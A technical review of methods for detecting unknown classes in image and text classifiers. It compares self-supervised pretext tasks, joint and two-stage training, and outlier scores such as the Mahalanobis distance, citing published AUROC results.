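Flipping and rotating did worse than AutoAugment at detecting unknown classes on all three datasets. On both digit datasets, accuracy on known classes was almost the same with every transformation, so poorer classification does not explain the difference. On CIFAR-10, where overfitting is a bigger problem, adding AutoAugment to flips and rotations helped.

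However, the measure of resemblance does not fully predict these results. Azizmalayeri and Rohban classify flipping as a large departure from the data, but on CIFAR-10 it scored lower than AutoAugment (0.69 against 0.73). *Informed Mixing* (2025) also found that stronger transformations can help. Its method, which combines training images using maps of the regions a network relies on, raised the AUROC by over 3% compared with training without extra transformations. Azizmalayeri and Rohban found that a simpler way of mixing images departs strongly from the training data, but they did not test its effect on detection.

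Azizmalayeri and Rohban also warn against supervised contrastive training, which pulls together the representations of images with the same label and pushes other images away. An unknown image usually resembles one known class more than the others, so they argue that the network will draw it towards that class and away from the rest. In their plots of TinyImageNet representations, unknown classes gathered beside known ones after contrastive training but were more scattered after standard training. Standard training also gave a higher AUROC in five of six comparisons across two networks and three datasets. They attribute the one exception, the smaller network on CIFAR-10, to that network's weaker ability to classify the known classes.

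The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the contrastive loss never acts on unknown images directly and cross-entropy also groups images by class. Researchers still use supervised contrastive losses, for example in some of the experiments in *Boosting Open Set Recognition Performance through Modulated Representation Learning* (2025).

### Choosing without seeing the unknown classes

Salehi and colleagues list the design of suitable pretext tasks among the open challenges of the field. Much of the work on choosing a transformation without labels assumes a collection of unlabelled data that already contains anomalies. Yoo et al., in *DSV*, use such data to choose among trained detectors. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2023), in *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, adjust the transformation during training instead:

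1. Train the detector to separate normal images from transformed copies.
2. Encode the normal images, the copies and the unlabelled data.
3. Change the transformation, for example its angle, so that the normal images and copies together lie closer to the unlabelled data.
4. Repeat until the transformation settles.

The idea is that normal images already account for the normal part of the unlabelled data, so any remaining distance comes from a mismatch between the transformed copies and the anomalies. This method beat the four baselines on 16 of 18 tasks with pairs of digits, but had the best result on only nine of 23 kinds of industrial defect. For metal contamination on carpet, its AUROC was 0.076, while a method without transformed copies reached 0.739.

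Graph detectors are also sensitive to such settings. Li, Wang and van Leeuwen (2025), in *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, varied the self-supervised settings of ten detectors, including how they sample subgraphs. The worst AUROC was between 7% and 30% below the best, depending on the detector and averaged over datasets. To choose a setting without labels, they take the k inputs with the highest outlier scores as presumed anomalies and compute

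T = (μ_O − μ_I) / √(δ_O² + δ_I²)

where μ_O and δ_O² are the mean and variance of the scores of the presumed anomalies, and μ_I and δ_I² those of all other inputs. They choose the setting with the largest T. On average, the result was better than the median setting for eight of the ten detectors, but between 1.7% and 14.1% below the best. T rewards a clear gap between the scores, even if the detector has put the wrong inputs above it.

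These methods suit a system that has already collected unlabelled inputs during deployment, some of them from new classes. They do not help before the first unknown class appears, and a transformation tuned to one new class may not suit the next.

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DuoAD*, describe a test that needs no anomalies. A large pre-trained vision transformer encodes unlabelled images of one kind of product, and S(X) is the average cosine similarity between representations of different images in the set X. They accept a transformation φ if

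S(φ(X)) ≥ S(X) / (1 + τ)

where τ is a tolerance. If the average similarity is 0.80 and τ is 0.05, it may fall to about 0.76. A transformation that disrupts the usual pose or structure should lower it further. DuoAD adds the accepted copies to its examples of normal products, so the test looks for transformations that leave an image normal, which is also what DTAE needs. The benefit was small, however. On two collections of industrial defects, choosing transformations this way changed the AUROC by between −0.001 and +0.002. With several known classes, it would probably be safer to apply the test to each class separately, because a change that ruins only the 6s might hardly affect an average over all digits.

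Open set recognition allows another option because the known classes have labels. With six known classes, a researcher could pre-train and fine-tune on four, use the other two as stand-ins for unknown classes, and repeat this with different pairs for each candidate transformation. The researcher would then train a final network on all six classes, using the transformation with the best average result. This takes many training runs, and it works only if the real unknown classes differ from the known ones in ways similar to the stand-ins. It would at least have exposed a failure as large as subgraph sampling's without using the test classes.

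## Does the pretext task work better alongside the labels than before them?

In the two-stage training that Jia and Chan tested, the pretext task ends before the labels come in. Nothing afterwards stops the encoder from losing features that the labels do not require. Joint training uses both signals in every update, by minimising

L = L_class + λ · L_pretext

where λ sets the weight of the pretext task. Once the network classifies its training images almost perfectly, the first term has little further effect on the encoder. The second term continues to act, so the encoder has to keep the features that the pretext task uses.

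Joint training also produces a working pretext head (the output layers for the pretext task), which two-stage training discards. The head's error on a test input can serve as an outlier score, as in the single-class detectors of Yoo and colleagues. So if a jointly trained detector does better, the cause may be a better encoder, a better score or both.

### Predicting rotations while learning the classes

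Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, turned RotNet's task into a second task for an ordinary classifier. A class head and a rotation head read the same vector from the encoder. If R_r(x) is image x turned by angle r, the loss for an image of class y is

L = −log p(y | x) − Σ_r log p_rot(r | R_r(x))

with r running over 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the second term to teach the network about shape. Stripes may be enough to recognise a zebra, but they do not show whether it is upside down.

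At test time, the outlier score combines both heads:

score = −KL(U ‖ p) + ¼ Σ_r [−log p_rot(r | R_r(x))]

KL(U ‖ p) measures how far the class probabilities p are from the uniform distribution U. It is zero when all classes are equally likely and grows as the prediction becomes more confident. The paper prints this term with a plus sign, which would give high outlier scores to inputs that are classified confidently, so Hendrycks and colleagues presumably used the minus sign.

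Suppose there are two known classes and the network gives two inputs the same class probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1. The first term is then −0.51 for both. If the rotation head gives the correct angle a probability of 0.9 for every copy of the first input, the second term is 0.11 and the score is about −0.4. If it gives the correct angle only 0.4 for every copy of the second input, the second term is 0.92 and the score is about 0.4. The rotation error therefore separates the two inputs even though their class probabilities are the same.

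The table compares this detector with the maximum softmax probability of a network trained without the rotation task. The known classes are those of CIFAR-10, and the results are averages over five runs. The false positive rate is measured at the threshold that catches 95% of the outliers.

| Outliers | AUROC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.963 → 0.990 | 8.1% → 1.2% |
| Textures | 0.879 → 0.974 | 45.4% → 8.9% |
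| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.919 → 0.989 | 25.7% → 2.7% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.885 → 0.932 | 39.5% → 28.7% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.877 → 0.922 | 46.0% → 38.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects and animals) | 0.872 → 0.909 | 45.9% → 44.9% |
| Mean of all eight sets | 0.914 → 0.962 | 28.7% → 16.0% |

CIFAR-100 is the closest of these to open set recognition, and there the false positive rate barely changed. The gain in AUROC came at stricter thresholds. The area under the precision-recall curve, which depends heavily on the inputs with the highest outlier scores, rose from 0.541 to 0.677. Rotation prediction helped catch the more obvious unknown images with fewer false alarms but did almost nothing for the hardest ones.

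A likely reason is that noise and many textures have no right way up, so the rotation head fails on them. Objects in CIFAR-100 usually have one, and both datasets share cues such as sky above and ground below, so the head can often predict the rotation angle correctly for unknown objects too.

These results do not show how much the encoder improved, because both the training and the score changed. Switching from the maximum softmax probability to the KL term probably matters little, since Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two performed similarly. But the rotation error adds information that the old score lacked. Scoring the jointly trained network by its class probabilities alone would isolate the effect on the encoder. Adding the error of a separate rotation network to a plain classifier's score would show whether the two tasks need to share an encoder.

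*Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) includes the first of these tests, on a harder problem in which one breed of dog is unknown. With the maximum softmax probability as the score, adding rotation prediction improved detection for four of seven breeds and worsened it for three. With ODIN, a refinement of that score, it improved detection for three and worsened it for four. Accuracy on the known breeds changed by less than one percentage point. For classes this similar, the rotation task had no consistent effect on how well the class head detected the unknown breed.

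With only one known class, there are no class labels to combine with the pretext task, so the pretext error is the whole score. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to predict rotations and shifts on one CIFAR-10 class at a time, treating the other nine as unknown. The mean AUROC was 0.901, compared with 0.873 for a network that learned to separate the class from a large collection of outside images. In a similar test with 30 ImageNet classes, the figures were 0.857 and 0.561. The pretext error can evidently detect unknown classes without a classifier, though how well depends on the class. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.969 for cars and 0.775 for airplanes.

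### Classifying and rebuilding at once

Yoshihashi, Shao and colleagues (2018), in *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition*, use reconstruction as the second task. Their method, CROSR, works as follows:

1. The network turns an image into class scores y and a compact representation z, which collects 32 numbers from each of several layers.
2. A decoder rebuilds the image from z. Training minimises the sum of cross-entropy and reconstruction error, with equal weights.
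3. After training, CROSR averages the combined vector [y, z] over each known class i to get a mean μ_i.
4. For a test image, it computes ‖[y, z] − μ_i‖ and passes this distance to OpenMax, which normally uses y alone.

Suppose a known class has an average y of (5, 0) and an average z of 1, and an unknown image produces y = (5, 0) and z = 4. OpenMax computes a distance of 0 from the class average, and CROSR computes a distance of 3. CROSR draws z from several layers because, according to Salehi and colleagues, the layer just before the classification output has lost too much information to separate known from unknown inputs. Like CROSR, feature decoupling gives each task its own outputs, but it discards one set after pre-training, while CROSR keeps both for detection.

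CROSR's experiments separate the effect of training from the effect of the score. The table gives F1 averaged over the ten known classes and "unknown". Omniglot is a collection of handwritten letters, and DenseNet is deeper than the plain network.

| Known data, outliers and network | Labels only, OpenMax | Joint training, OpenMax | Joint training, CROSR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Omniglot, plain | 0.680 | 0.780 | 0.793 |
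| MNIST, noise, plain | 0.890 | 0.826 | 0.826 |
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet crops, plain | 0.660 | 0.655 | 0.721 |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN crops, plain | 0.657 | 0.656 | 0.720 |
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet crops, DenseNet | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN crops, DenseNet | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.714 |

The source of the benefit varied with the network and the data. On photographs, joint training helped the plain network only when the detector also used z. With DenseNet, the gain was smaller and came mostly from joint training. On digits, joint training helped against letters but made the detector worse against pure noise, the easiest outliers. Accuracy on known classes hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the plain network scored 93.4% without reconstruction and 93.0% with it.

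The compactness of z also mattered. Without the bottlenecks, adding the reconstruction features to the score lowered F1 on the ImageNet crops from 0.653 to 0.621. Yoshihashi and colleagues attribute the drop to outliers being harder to detect in spaces with many dimensions.

CROSR uses a single centre for each class. *Open-Set Recognition with Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (2020) combines reconstruction with a model that allows several subclusters within a class. Such a model might suit the malware families that split into separate clusters in Jia and Chan's plots.

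### Labels first, reconstruction second

Oza and Patel (2019) reverse the usual order in *C2AE*. They train an encoder and classifier with cross-entropy, freeze both, and then train a decoder, so reconstruction does not influence the encoder.

The decoder receives the representation together with a class label. If the label is correct, the decoder's target is the input image. If the label is wrong, its target is an image from another class, so it learns to reconstruct the input badly. The loss is

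L = α · ‖x − x̂_match‖₁ + (1 − α) · ‖x′ − x̂_non-match‖₁

where x̂_match and x̂_non-match are the outputs for the correct and the wrong label, x′ is the image from another class, ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between pixels, and α is 0.9. At test time, the decoder tries every known label in turn, and the smallest reconstruction error is the outlier score. With six known classes, an unknown image should produce six bad reconstructions, while a known image should produce one good one. The cost is one pass through the decoder per known class.

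On CIFAR-10, with six known classes and four unknown, C2AE reached an AUROC of 0.895, compared with 0.677 for the softmax score. If the comparison is fair, the whole gain came from a better score, and an encoder trained only with cross-entropy kept enough information to detect many unknown images. That would weaken the case that the pretext task must shape the encoder. However, Oza and Patel took the softmax figure from an earlier paper, which may have used different random choices of known classes.

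Geng and colleagues suggest that CROSR succeeds because it learns classification and reconstruction together, and that C2AE succeeds because it keeps classification and detection apart. These opposite explanations could both be true, but it may matter more that both methods use a reconstruction task to detect unknown inputs.

### Combining reconstruction and self-supervision

Perera, Morariu and colleagues (2020), in *Generative-Discriminative Feature Representations for Open-Set Recognition*, use both kinds of task. They first train a generative model on the known classes, and then give the classifier each image together with the model's version of it. The classifier learns to be confident only when the two are consistent, which should be rare for an unknown class. Alongside the classification loss l_c, they train on a self-supervised loss l_ss:

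l = α₁ · l_c + α₂ · l_ss

In a supplement, Perera and colleagues vary the weights, with the animals in CIFAR-10 as known classes and the vehicles as unknown.

| α₁ (labels) | α₂ (self-supervision) | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 90.8% | 0.888 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 91.9% | 0.884 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 91.8% | 0.874 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 92.5% | 0.891 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 92.7% | 0.899 |

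They conclude that a low weight for self-supervision works best, and report that removing it altogether makes detection worse. Too much weight on the pretext task also seems to reduce accuracy, a problem that two-stage training avoids because it ends by training the encoder on the labels alone. But each row is one run with the same seed and split, and the AUROC does not rise steadily, so a difference of one or two hundredths could be chance.

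*Open-Set Recognition* (2021) collects the published AUROCs of all three methods. The networks in the table have similar designs, except for CROSR's.

| Unknown classes from | Softmax | OpenMax | CROSR | C2AE | Perera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.978 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.989 | – |
| SVHN | 0.886 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.922 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.695 | – | 0.895 | 0.807 |
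| TinyImageNet | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.589 | 0.748 | 0.608 |

CROSR's gains over OpenMax are small here, and Yoshihashi and colleagues acknowledge that their improvements over competing methods are within the error bars. Perera and colleagues' method scored higher with a larger network, reaching 0.831 on CIFAR-10 and 0.647 on TinyImageNet, so differences between methods may be partly due to the network.

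These scores are no longer competitive. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (2023) lists a hybrid method from 2020 that scored 0.950 on CIFAR-10 and 0.793 on TinyImageNet, higher than all three.

### Contrastive training: CSI

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, build on SimCLR, which pulls together two views of one image and pushes different images apart. CSI also pushes an image away from its own rotated copies. With four rotations and two views of each, a batch of N images gives 8N views, and the only positive example for a view is the other view of the same image at the same angle. A second loss trains a head to name the angle. The basic detection score is

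s(x) = max_m cos(z(x), z(x_m)) · ‖z(x)‖

where x_m runs over the training images. Here, a high value indicates a known input, because contrastive training tends to give known images long vectors as well as close neighbours. The full score adds up this quantity over the rotated copies of x and includes the output of the rotation head.

CSI's detection performance depends heavily on how it uses rotation. In tests with one known CIFAR-10 class at a time, SimCLR without rotation had a mean AUROC of 0.879. Treating rotated copies as matching views lowered it to 0.765, while pushing them apart and predicting the angle raised it to 0.943. This fits the contrast between DTAE, which aligns rotated copies with the original, and DeepSAD, which separates them. On textures, which rotation changes little, using rotated copies as negative examples made CSI worse than plain SimCLR.

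About half of that improvement came from training. With only the basic score, the CSI network reached 0.913, so training accounts for 0.034 of the 0.064 gain and the richer score for the other 0.030. Training's share may be slightly larger, because the SimCLR figure appears to average over several random views of each test image, while the 0.913 uses one. CSI did not separate the known classes better than SimCLR. A linear classifier trained on all ten classes was 90.2% accurate with CSI's features and 90.5% with SimCLR's.

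The version of CSI that uses labels treats each combination of class and angle as a separate class, so ten classes become 40. It then trains a linear classifier on the resulting features. Tack and colleagues compare it with cross-entropy and supervised contrastive training, using the maximum softmax probability for all three.

| CIFAR-10 known | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive | CSI | CSI, averaged over four rotations |
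|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, SVHN | 0.886 | 0.973 | 0.965 | 0.979 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-100 | 0.858 | 0.886 | 0.905 | 0.922 |
| Accuracy on known classes | 93.0% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 96.1% |

The first three columns all use the same score, so they are better evidence than Hendrycks and colleagues' rotation experiment that a pretext task can improve the encoder. On CIFAR-100, CSI gained 0.047 over cross-entropy and 0.019 over supervised contrastive training. But accuracy also rose, so the encoder may simply have become better at classification.

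With 30 ImageNet classes as the known classes, supervised contrastive training without the rotation task did worse than cross-entropy on five of eight outlier sets, consistent with Azizmalayeri and Rohban's warning about this kind of training. CSI did better than cross-entropy on all eight, though in only a single run.

Tack and colleagues also found that a widely used set of resized LSUN and ImageNet images contained artefacts from faulty resizing, which made the outliers easy to spot. CROSR's tests on resized images used outliers from the same source, so the tests on cropped images are more reliable evidence.

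### Contrastive training: SSD

Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, train an encoder with SimCLR's loss and no labels, then measure the Mahalanobis distance of a test input from the mean μ of the training representations:

score = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The matrix Σ records how much the representations vary in each direction. Suppose one feature has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1. A value 5 away from the mean adds 25/100 = 0.25 to the score for the first feature and 25/1 = 25 for the second. The centroid rule uses plain distance, so it would count both as 25. Sehwag and colleagues found that the directions with the most variance dominate plain distance but do the least to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

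They also trained networks on labels for the same number of epochs and applied the same score to them. With CIFAR-10 known and CIFAR-100 unknown, both kinds of training reached 0.906. With the two datasets swapped, the network trained without labels did better (0.696 against 0.553). With ImageNet known and ImageNet-O (photographs from classes outside the training set) unknown, the network trained without labels reached only 0.452, which is worse than chance, while the network trained with labels reached 0.755.

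SSD+, an extension of SSD, uses labels by treating all images of one class as positive examples for each other. It doesn't add a second loss, so there is no weight λ to tune. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 it reached 0.934, compared with 0.929 for a method that adds a contrastive loss to cross-entropy and 0.922 for CSI. The second method used a network four times as wide and CSI used a smaller one, so these figures do not show which way of combining labels with a contrastive task is best. Li and colleagues later reported that masked image modelling, with pre-training on large outside datasets, gave better results than CSI and SSD.

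### What a fair comparison would need

We can't tell whether joint training beats two-stage training by comparing results from different papers, because their baselines differ too much. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the softmax baseline is 0.858 in Tack's experiments, 0.872 in Hendrycks's and 0.898 in Sehwag's. This range of 0.040 is larger than the 0.037 that Hendrycks and colleagues gained from rotation prediction. Measured against Sehwag's baseline, the Hendrycks result of 0.909 would be a gain of only 0.011.

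A controlled test would train the same encoder in four ways on the same known classes:

1. Labels only.
2. The pretext task, then labels.
3. Both together throughout.
4. The pretext task, then both together.

All four networks should have the same amount of training, since Sehwag and colleagues found that the number of epochs strongly affects detection of CIFAR-100. The label-only network should get as many updates as the others, or the effect of extra training could be mistaken for a benefit of the pretext task. Researchers could choose λ by treating some of the known classes as unknown.

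Researchers should also test every network with the same two outlier scores, one based on the class head or class centroids alone and one that adds the pretext error. Networks 1 and 2 have no working rotation head after training, but researchers could train a new one on the frozen encoder. Its accuracy would show how much rotation information fine-tuning had erased, a loss that joint training is supposed to prevent.

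Existing experiments cover only parts of this design. Jia and Chan compared the first and second networks, and Hendrycks and colleagues compared the first and third for detection. In Jia and Chan's experiments on greyscale CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, pre-training with RotNet raised AUROC by 0.032. This is close to the 0.037 gain from joint rotation prediction on CIFAR-100, but the networks, unknown classes and scores all differed, and only the 0.037 includes the benefit of using the rotation error at test time.

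Hendrycks and colleagues did use the fourth procedure in an experiment with wrong training labels. They trained on rotations alone for 100 epochs and then on the combined loss for another 40. The average classification error on CIFAR-10 fell to 21.8%, from 27.4% with ordinary training. The experiment did not measure detection. Because it compared the procedure only with ordinary training, it also cannot show whether the early rotation training or the later combined loss reduced the error.

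## Does self-supervised pre-training on large outside datasets help?

Jia and Chan pre-trained on the known classes alone, so the encoder could learn only what those images contained. Most recent detectors instead start from an encoder already trained on millions of outside images, often from ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million photographs in some 21,000 classes. To do well on such varied images, an encoder needs many features that six known classes would not require.

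The outside images may include the classes that a benchmark holds out as unknown. This is less of a problem with self-supervised pre-training than with supervised pre-training, which uses labels to group the images of each class together. It therefore matters in every experiment whether labels for the outside images were used at any stage of training.

### MOOD and the Mahalanobis distance

The strongest claim for a pretext task on outside data comes from Li and colleagues, who subtitled their paper "Masked Image Modeling is All You Need". Their method, MOOD, has four stages:

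1. Pre-train a vision transformer on ImageNet-21k by masked image modelling, with visual tokens as targets, as in *BEiT*.
2. Train it to classify ImageNet-21k, using the labels.
3. Fine-tune it on the labelled known classes.
4. Use the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest known class as the outlier score.

Sehwag and colleagues measured the Mahalanobis distance from one overall mean, because SSD has no labels. With labels, each known class k has its own mean μ_k, and the score for a representation z is

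score = min_k (z − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

The matrix C records how the training representations vary around the means of their own classes:

C = (1/N) Σ_k Σ_{i in class k} (z_i − μ_k)(z_i − μ_k)ᵀ

This would be the centroid rule's score if the representations' features were uncorrelated and each had a variance of 1. Suppose instead that two known classes have their centroids at (0,0) and (10,0), and that the members of each class have a variance of 4 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second.

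| Input | Squared distance to nearest centroid | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Known, at (3,0) | 9 | 9/4 = 2.25 |
| Unknown, at (0,2) | 4 | 4/0.25 = 16 |

The centroid rule ranks the known input as more unusual than the unknown one. The Mahalanobis distance reverses the order, because class members often differ from the centroid by 3 in the first feature but almost never by 2 in the second.

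### What each stage of MOOD contributes

Li and colleagues tested the network after different combinations of stages. When the known data came from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, the outliers were house numbers (SVHN), scenes (LSUN) and the other CIFAR dataset. When the known data came from 30 ImageNet classes, the outliers came from seven collections, including flowers, food and textures. Three of the printed averages do not match the individual scores, so the table gives averages recomputed from those scores.

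| Training | CIFAR-10 known | CIFAR-100 known | ImageNet-30 known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked pre-training only | 0.745 | 0.622 | 0.511 |
| Masked, then ImageNet-21k labels | 0.931 | 0.782 | 0.985 |
| Masked, then known classes | 0.970 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| All three | 0.997 | 0.970 | 0.989 |

Masked image modelling alone is clearly not enough to detect unknown classes. On ImageNet-30, the encoder performed at chance until it was trained with labels. Its AUROC for flowers was 0.286, so flowers tended to lie closer to the known classes than the known test images did. It did well only on the LSUN scenes (AUROC 0.985 with CIFAR-10 as the known classes), perhaps because of resizing artefacts like those that Tack and colleagues found in a widely used version of that set.

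Fine-tuning on the known classes brought the largest improvement on both CIFAR datasets. The ImageNet-21k labels then added only 0.027 to the CIFAR-10 average, but their effect on new classes was larger. They raised the AUROC from 0.946 to 0.994 with CIFAR-10 known and CIFAR-100 unknown, and from 0.837 to 0.983 with the two datasets swapped. In both cases they closed about nine tenths of the gap to a perfect score.

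### Outside labels for the unknown classes

The ImageNet-21k labels probably cover many of the unknown classes. ImageNet-21k contains all 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet-1k collection. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) removed these classes from it, along with their broader and narrower categories and every class with fewer than 200 images, and still had 12,563 left. With that many classes, ImageNet-21k probably also includes the everyday objects and animals in CIFAR-100.

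At a threshold that accepts 95% of the known images, SSD+, which trains only on the known classes, mistook 48 of the CIFAR-100 tigers for cats, while MOOD mistook only 2. But ImageNet-1k has a tiger class, so MOOD's network had already learned from labelled tigers. Tigers were therefore not an unknown class for MOOD, although Li and colleagues present the result as a success at telling similar classes apart.

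Li and colleagues avoided the problem in one experiment, where they treated a single ImageNet-30 class as known and the other 29 as unknown. They left out the ImageNet-21k labels because these would have covered the unknown classes, and the mean AUROC was 0.920. In the same kind of test on CIFAR-10, they kept the labels, which raised the AUROC from 0.722 to 0.979.

They also object to training detectors on sample outliers, which they say "violates the original intention of OOD detection". MOOD scored slightly higher than a detector trained on ten outliers per class (0.9941 against 0.9929), and they stress that MOOD used none. But if ImageNet-21k includes the outlier classes, MOOD was trained on many labelled examples of them.

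A follow-up paper, *MOODv2* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), acknowledges that CIFAR and similar benchmarks probably overlap with ImageNet-21k. Such overlap seems to make detection easier in most cases, according to *In or Out?* (2023).

### Masked or supervised pre-training?

The original MOOD paper also compares pretext tasks with ordinary supervised pre-training on ImageNet-21k. When CIFAR-10 provides the known classes, it reports an average of 0.997 for masked image modelling and 0.985 for classification. With CIFAR-100, the averages are 0.970 and 0.867. But the network used for the masked image modelling figures was also trained on the ImageNet-21k labels. The ablation reports results for masked image modelling without those labels. MoCo v3, the contrastive method in the table, is similar to SimCLR.

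| Pre-training on ImageNet-21k | CIFAR-10 known, average | CIFAR-10 known, CIFAR-100 unknown | CIFAR-100 known, average | CIFAR-100 known, CIFAR-10 unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.867 | 0.935 |
| Contrastive | 0.936 | 0.924 | 0.758 | 0.728 |
| Masked | 0.970 | 0.946 | 0.896 | 0.837 |
| Masked, then labels | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.970 | 0.983 |

In both columns with new classes, supervised pre-training beat masked pre-training, by 0.040 and 0.098. When CIFAR-100 was the known dataset, the masked network had the better average only because it rejected house numbers much better (0.937 against 0.780) and scenes somewhat better. Masked pre-training beat contrastive pre-training throughout.

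Combining masked pre-training with labelled training worked better than using either alone. Adding masked pre-training before the labelled stage raised the AUROC for new classes from 0.986 to 0.994 in one comparison and from 0.935 to 0.983 in another. This is the best evidence in the paper that the pretext task adds something that labels do not. The second gain may be overstated, though, because Li and colleagues also quote an earlier study in which a supervised vision transformer reached 0.955 on the same pair of datasets, above their 0.935 baseline. The combined network also trained on ImageNet-21k twice, so part of the gain could come from the extra training.

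### How much depends on the score

The choice of outlier score also changes these results. The table shows the complete MOOD network with several scores. Entropy is high when the class probabilities are spread evenly. The energy score, −log Σ exp(v_j), is high when all the class scores v_j are low.

| Score | CIFAR-10 known | CIFAR-100 known | ImageNet-30 known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.884 | 0.832 | 0.903 |
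| Entropy | 0.984 | 0.922 | 0.883 |
| Energy | 0.982 | 0.908 | 0.856 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.997 | 0.970 | 0.989 |

The table's comparison of the softmax score with the Mahalanobis distance, which shows AUROC on CIFAR-10 rising from 0.884 to 0.997, is almost certainly wrong. The softmax row probably describes a different network. Its results for house numbers and CIFAR-100, 0.886 and 0.858, are exactly what Tack and colleagues reported for a network trained from scratch, and Li and colleagues list the same row elsewhere as an earlier baseline method.

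Entropy uses the same class probabilities as the softmax score, so it makes a fairer comparison. The Mahalanobis distance beat entropy by 0.013 with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, 0.048 with CIFAR-100 and 0.106 with ImageNet-30. In *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026), distances also beat the maximum softmax probability with the DINOv2, CLIP and BEiT encoders.

### What MOODv2 changed

*MOODv2* drops the separate fine-tuning for each known dataset. Every network in its experiments is pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned once on the labels of ImageNet-1k. The encoder therefore never trains on CIFAR-10 when that is the known dataset, but it has trained on the labelled known classes when the known dataset is ImageNet-1k.

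It also replaces the Mahalanobis distance with a score called ViM, which combines the representation with the class scores. ViM finds the directions in which the training representations vary most and measures the length r of whatever part of z lies outside them. It then treats αr, where α is a constant for each network, as the class score of an additional "unknown" class:

score = exp(αr) / [Σ exp(v_j) + exp(αr)]

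If α = 1 and the two known classes have scores of 4 and 1, an input with r = 3 gets an outlier score of 0.26 and one with r = 6 gets 0.88.

With ImageNet-1k as the known classes, masked pre-training followed by training on labels reached an average AUROC of 0.957. The supervised network reached 0.777 with ViM and 0.814 with its best detection score, and DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, reached at most 0.676. Li and colleagues conclude from these figures that reconstruction is far superior to other kinds of pre-training.

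However, the comparison networks in *MOODv2* did suspiciously badly. On the iNaturalist photographs of plant and animal species, its supervised transformer had a false positive rate of 81.6% with the Mahalanobis distance. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, measured 5.8% for a transformer of the same size trained on the same sequence of datasets. For DINOv2, they measured a false positive rate of 1.4%, while *MOODv2* reports an AUROC of 0.631, not far above chance. The checkpoints differ, but that can hardly explain such large gaps, so *MOODv2* probably exaggerates the advantage of masked pre-training.

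Li and colleagues chose new outlier sets, which they call unnatural, to rule out overlap with the pre-training data. But one of these sets, iNaturalist, consists of ordinary photographs of species, and the pre-training data, ImageNet-21k, includes many plants and animals. Blur could also explain the AUROC of 0.9998 with CIFAR-10 as the known dataset. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels and look blurred when enlarged to the network's input size, so a detector could score well just by responding to the blur.

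### Does the encoder need fine-tuning at all?

A frozen encoder keeps everything it learned in pre-training, and one copy can serve many tasks. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023), an early test of this option for language, compared frozen and fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, a language model pre-trained to predict hidden words. The table gives the AUROC with the Mahalanobis distance.

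| Known texts | Unknown texts | Frozen | Fine-tuned with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a logic test | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| Film reviews | Film reviews from another dataset | 0.996 | 0.893 |
| News items | News items in held-out categories | 0.550 | 0.877 |

The frozen model detected unknown texts almost perfectly when they came from a different source, but it was close to useless when only their category was new. Uppaal and colleagues explain this with plots of the representations. The frozen model puts all texts from one source into one cluster, so texts from another source are easy to spot, but old and new categories are mixed together. Fine-tuning splits the cluster by category. This makes new categories easier to detect, but texts from another source then tend to fall between the clusters, where they are harder to detect.

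Only the last row is open set recognition in the strict sense, and there fine-tuning was essential. The frozen model failed partly because of the Mahalanobis distance score. Replacing that score with the distance to the nearest training examples raised the model's AUROC to 0.816, compared with 0.925 after fine-tuning.

In one variant in this study, Uppaal and colleagues followed the outside pre-training with a pretext task on the known classes, continuing the hidden-word task for three passes over the known texts before fine-tuning. On the held-out news categories, this gave 0.876 with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.918 with nearest neighbours, slightly below the results without this step. After so much pre-training on outside text, a little more on the known texts apparently did not help.

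Vision detectors are similarly biased towards detecting changes of source. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compared images at similar distances from the known ones and found that modern detectors responded more strongly to a known class in an unusual style than to a new class. A high score for separating known images from those of another dataset is therefore weak evidence that a detector will detect new classes.

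### Newer frozen encoders

The gap has narrowed since then. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested 59 combinations of frozen encoder and task, 51 with images and 8 with text. Their detectors use only unlabelled known inputs. The simpler one uses the Mahalanobis distance from a single mean, as in SSD, but adds a small constant to every variance so that the covariance matrix always has an inverse.

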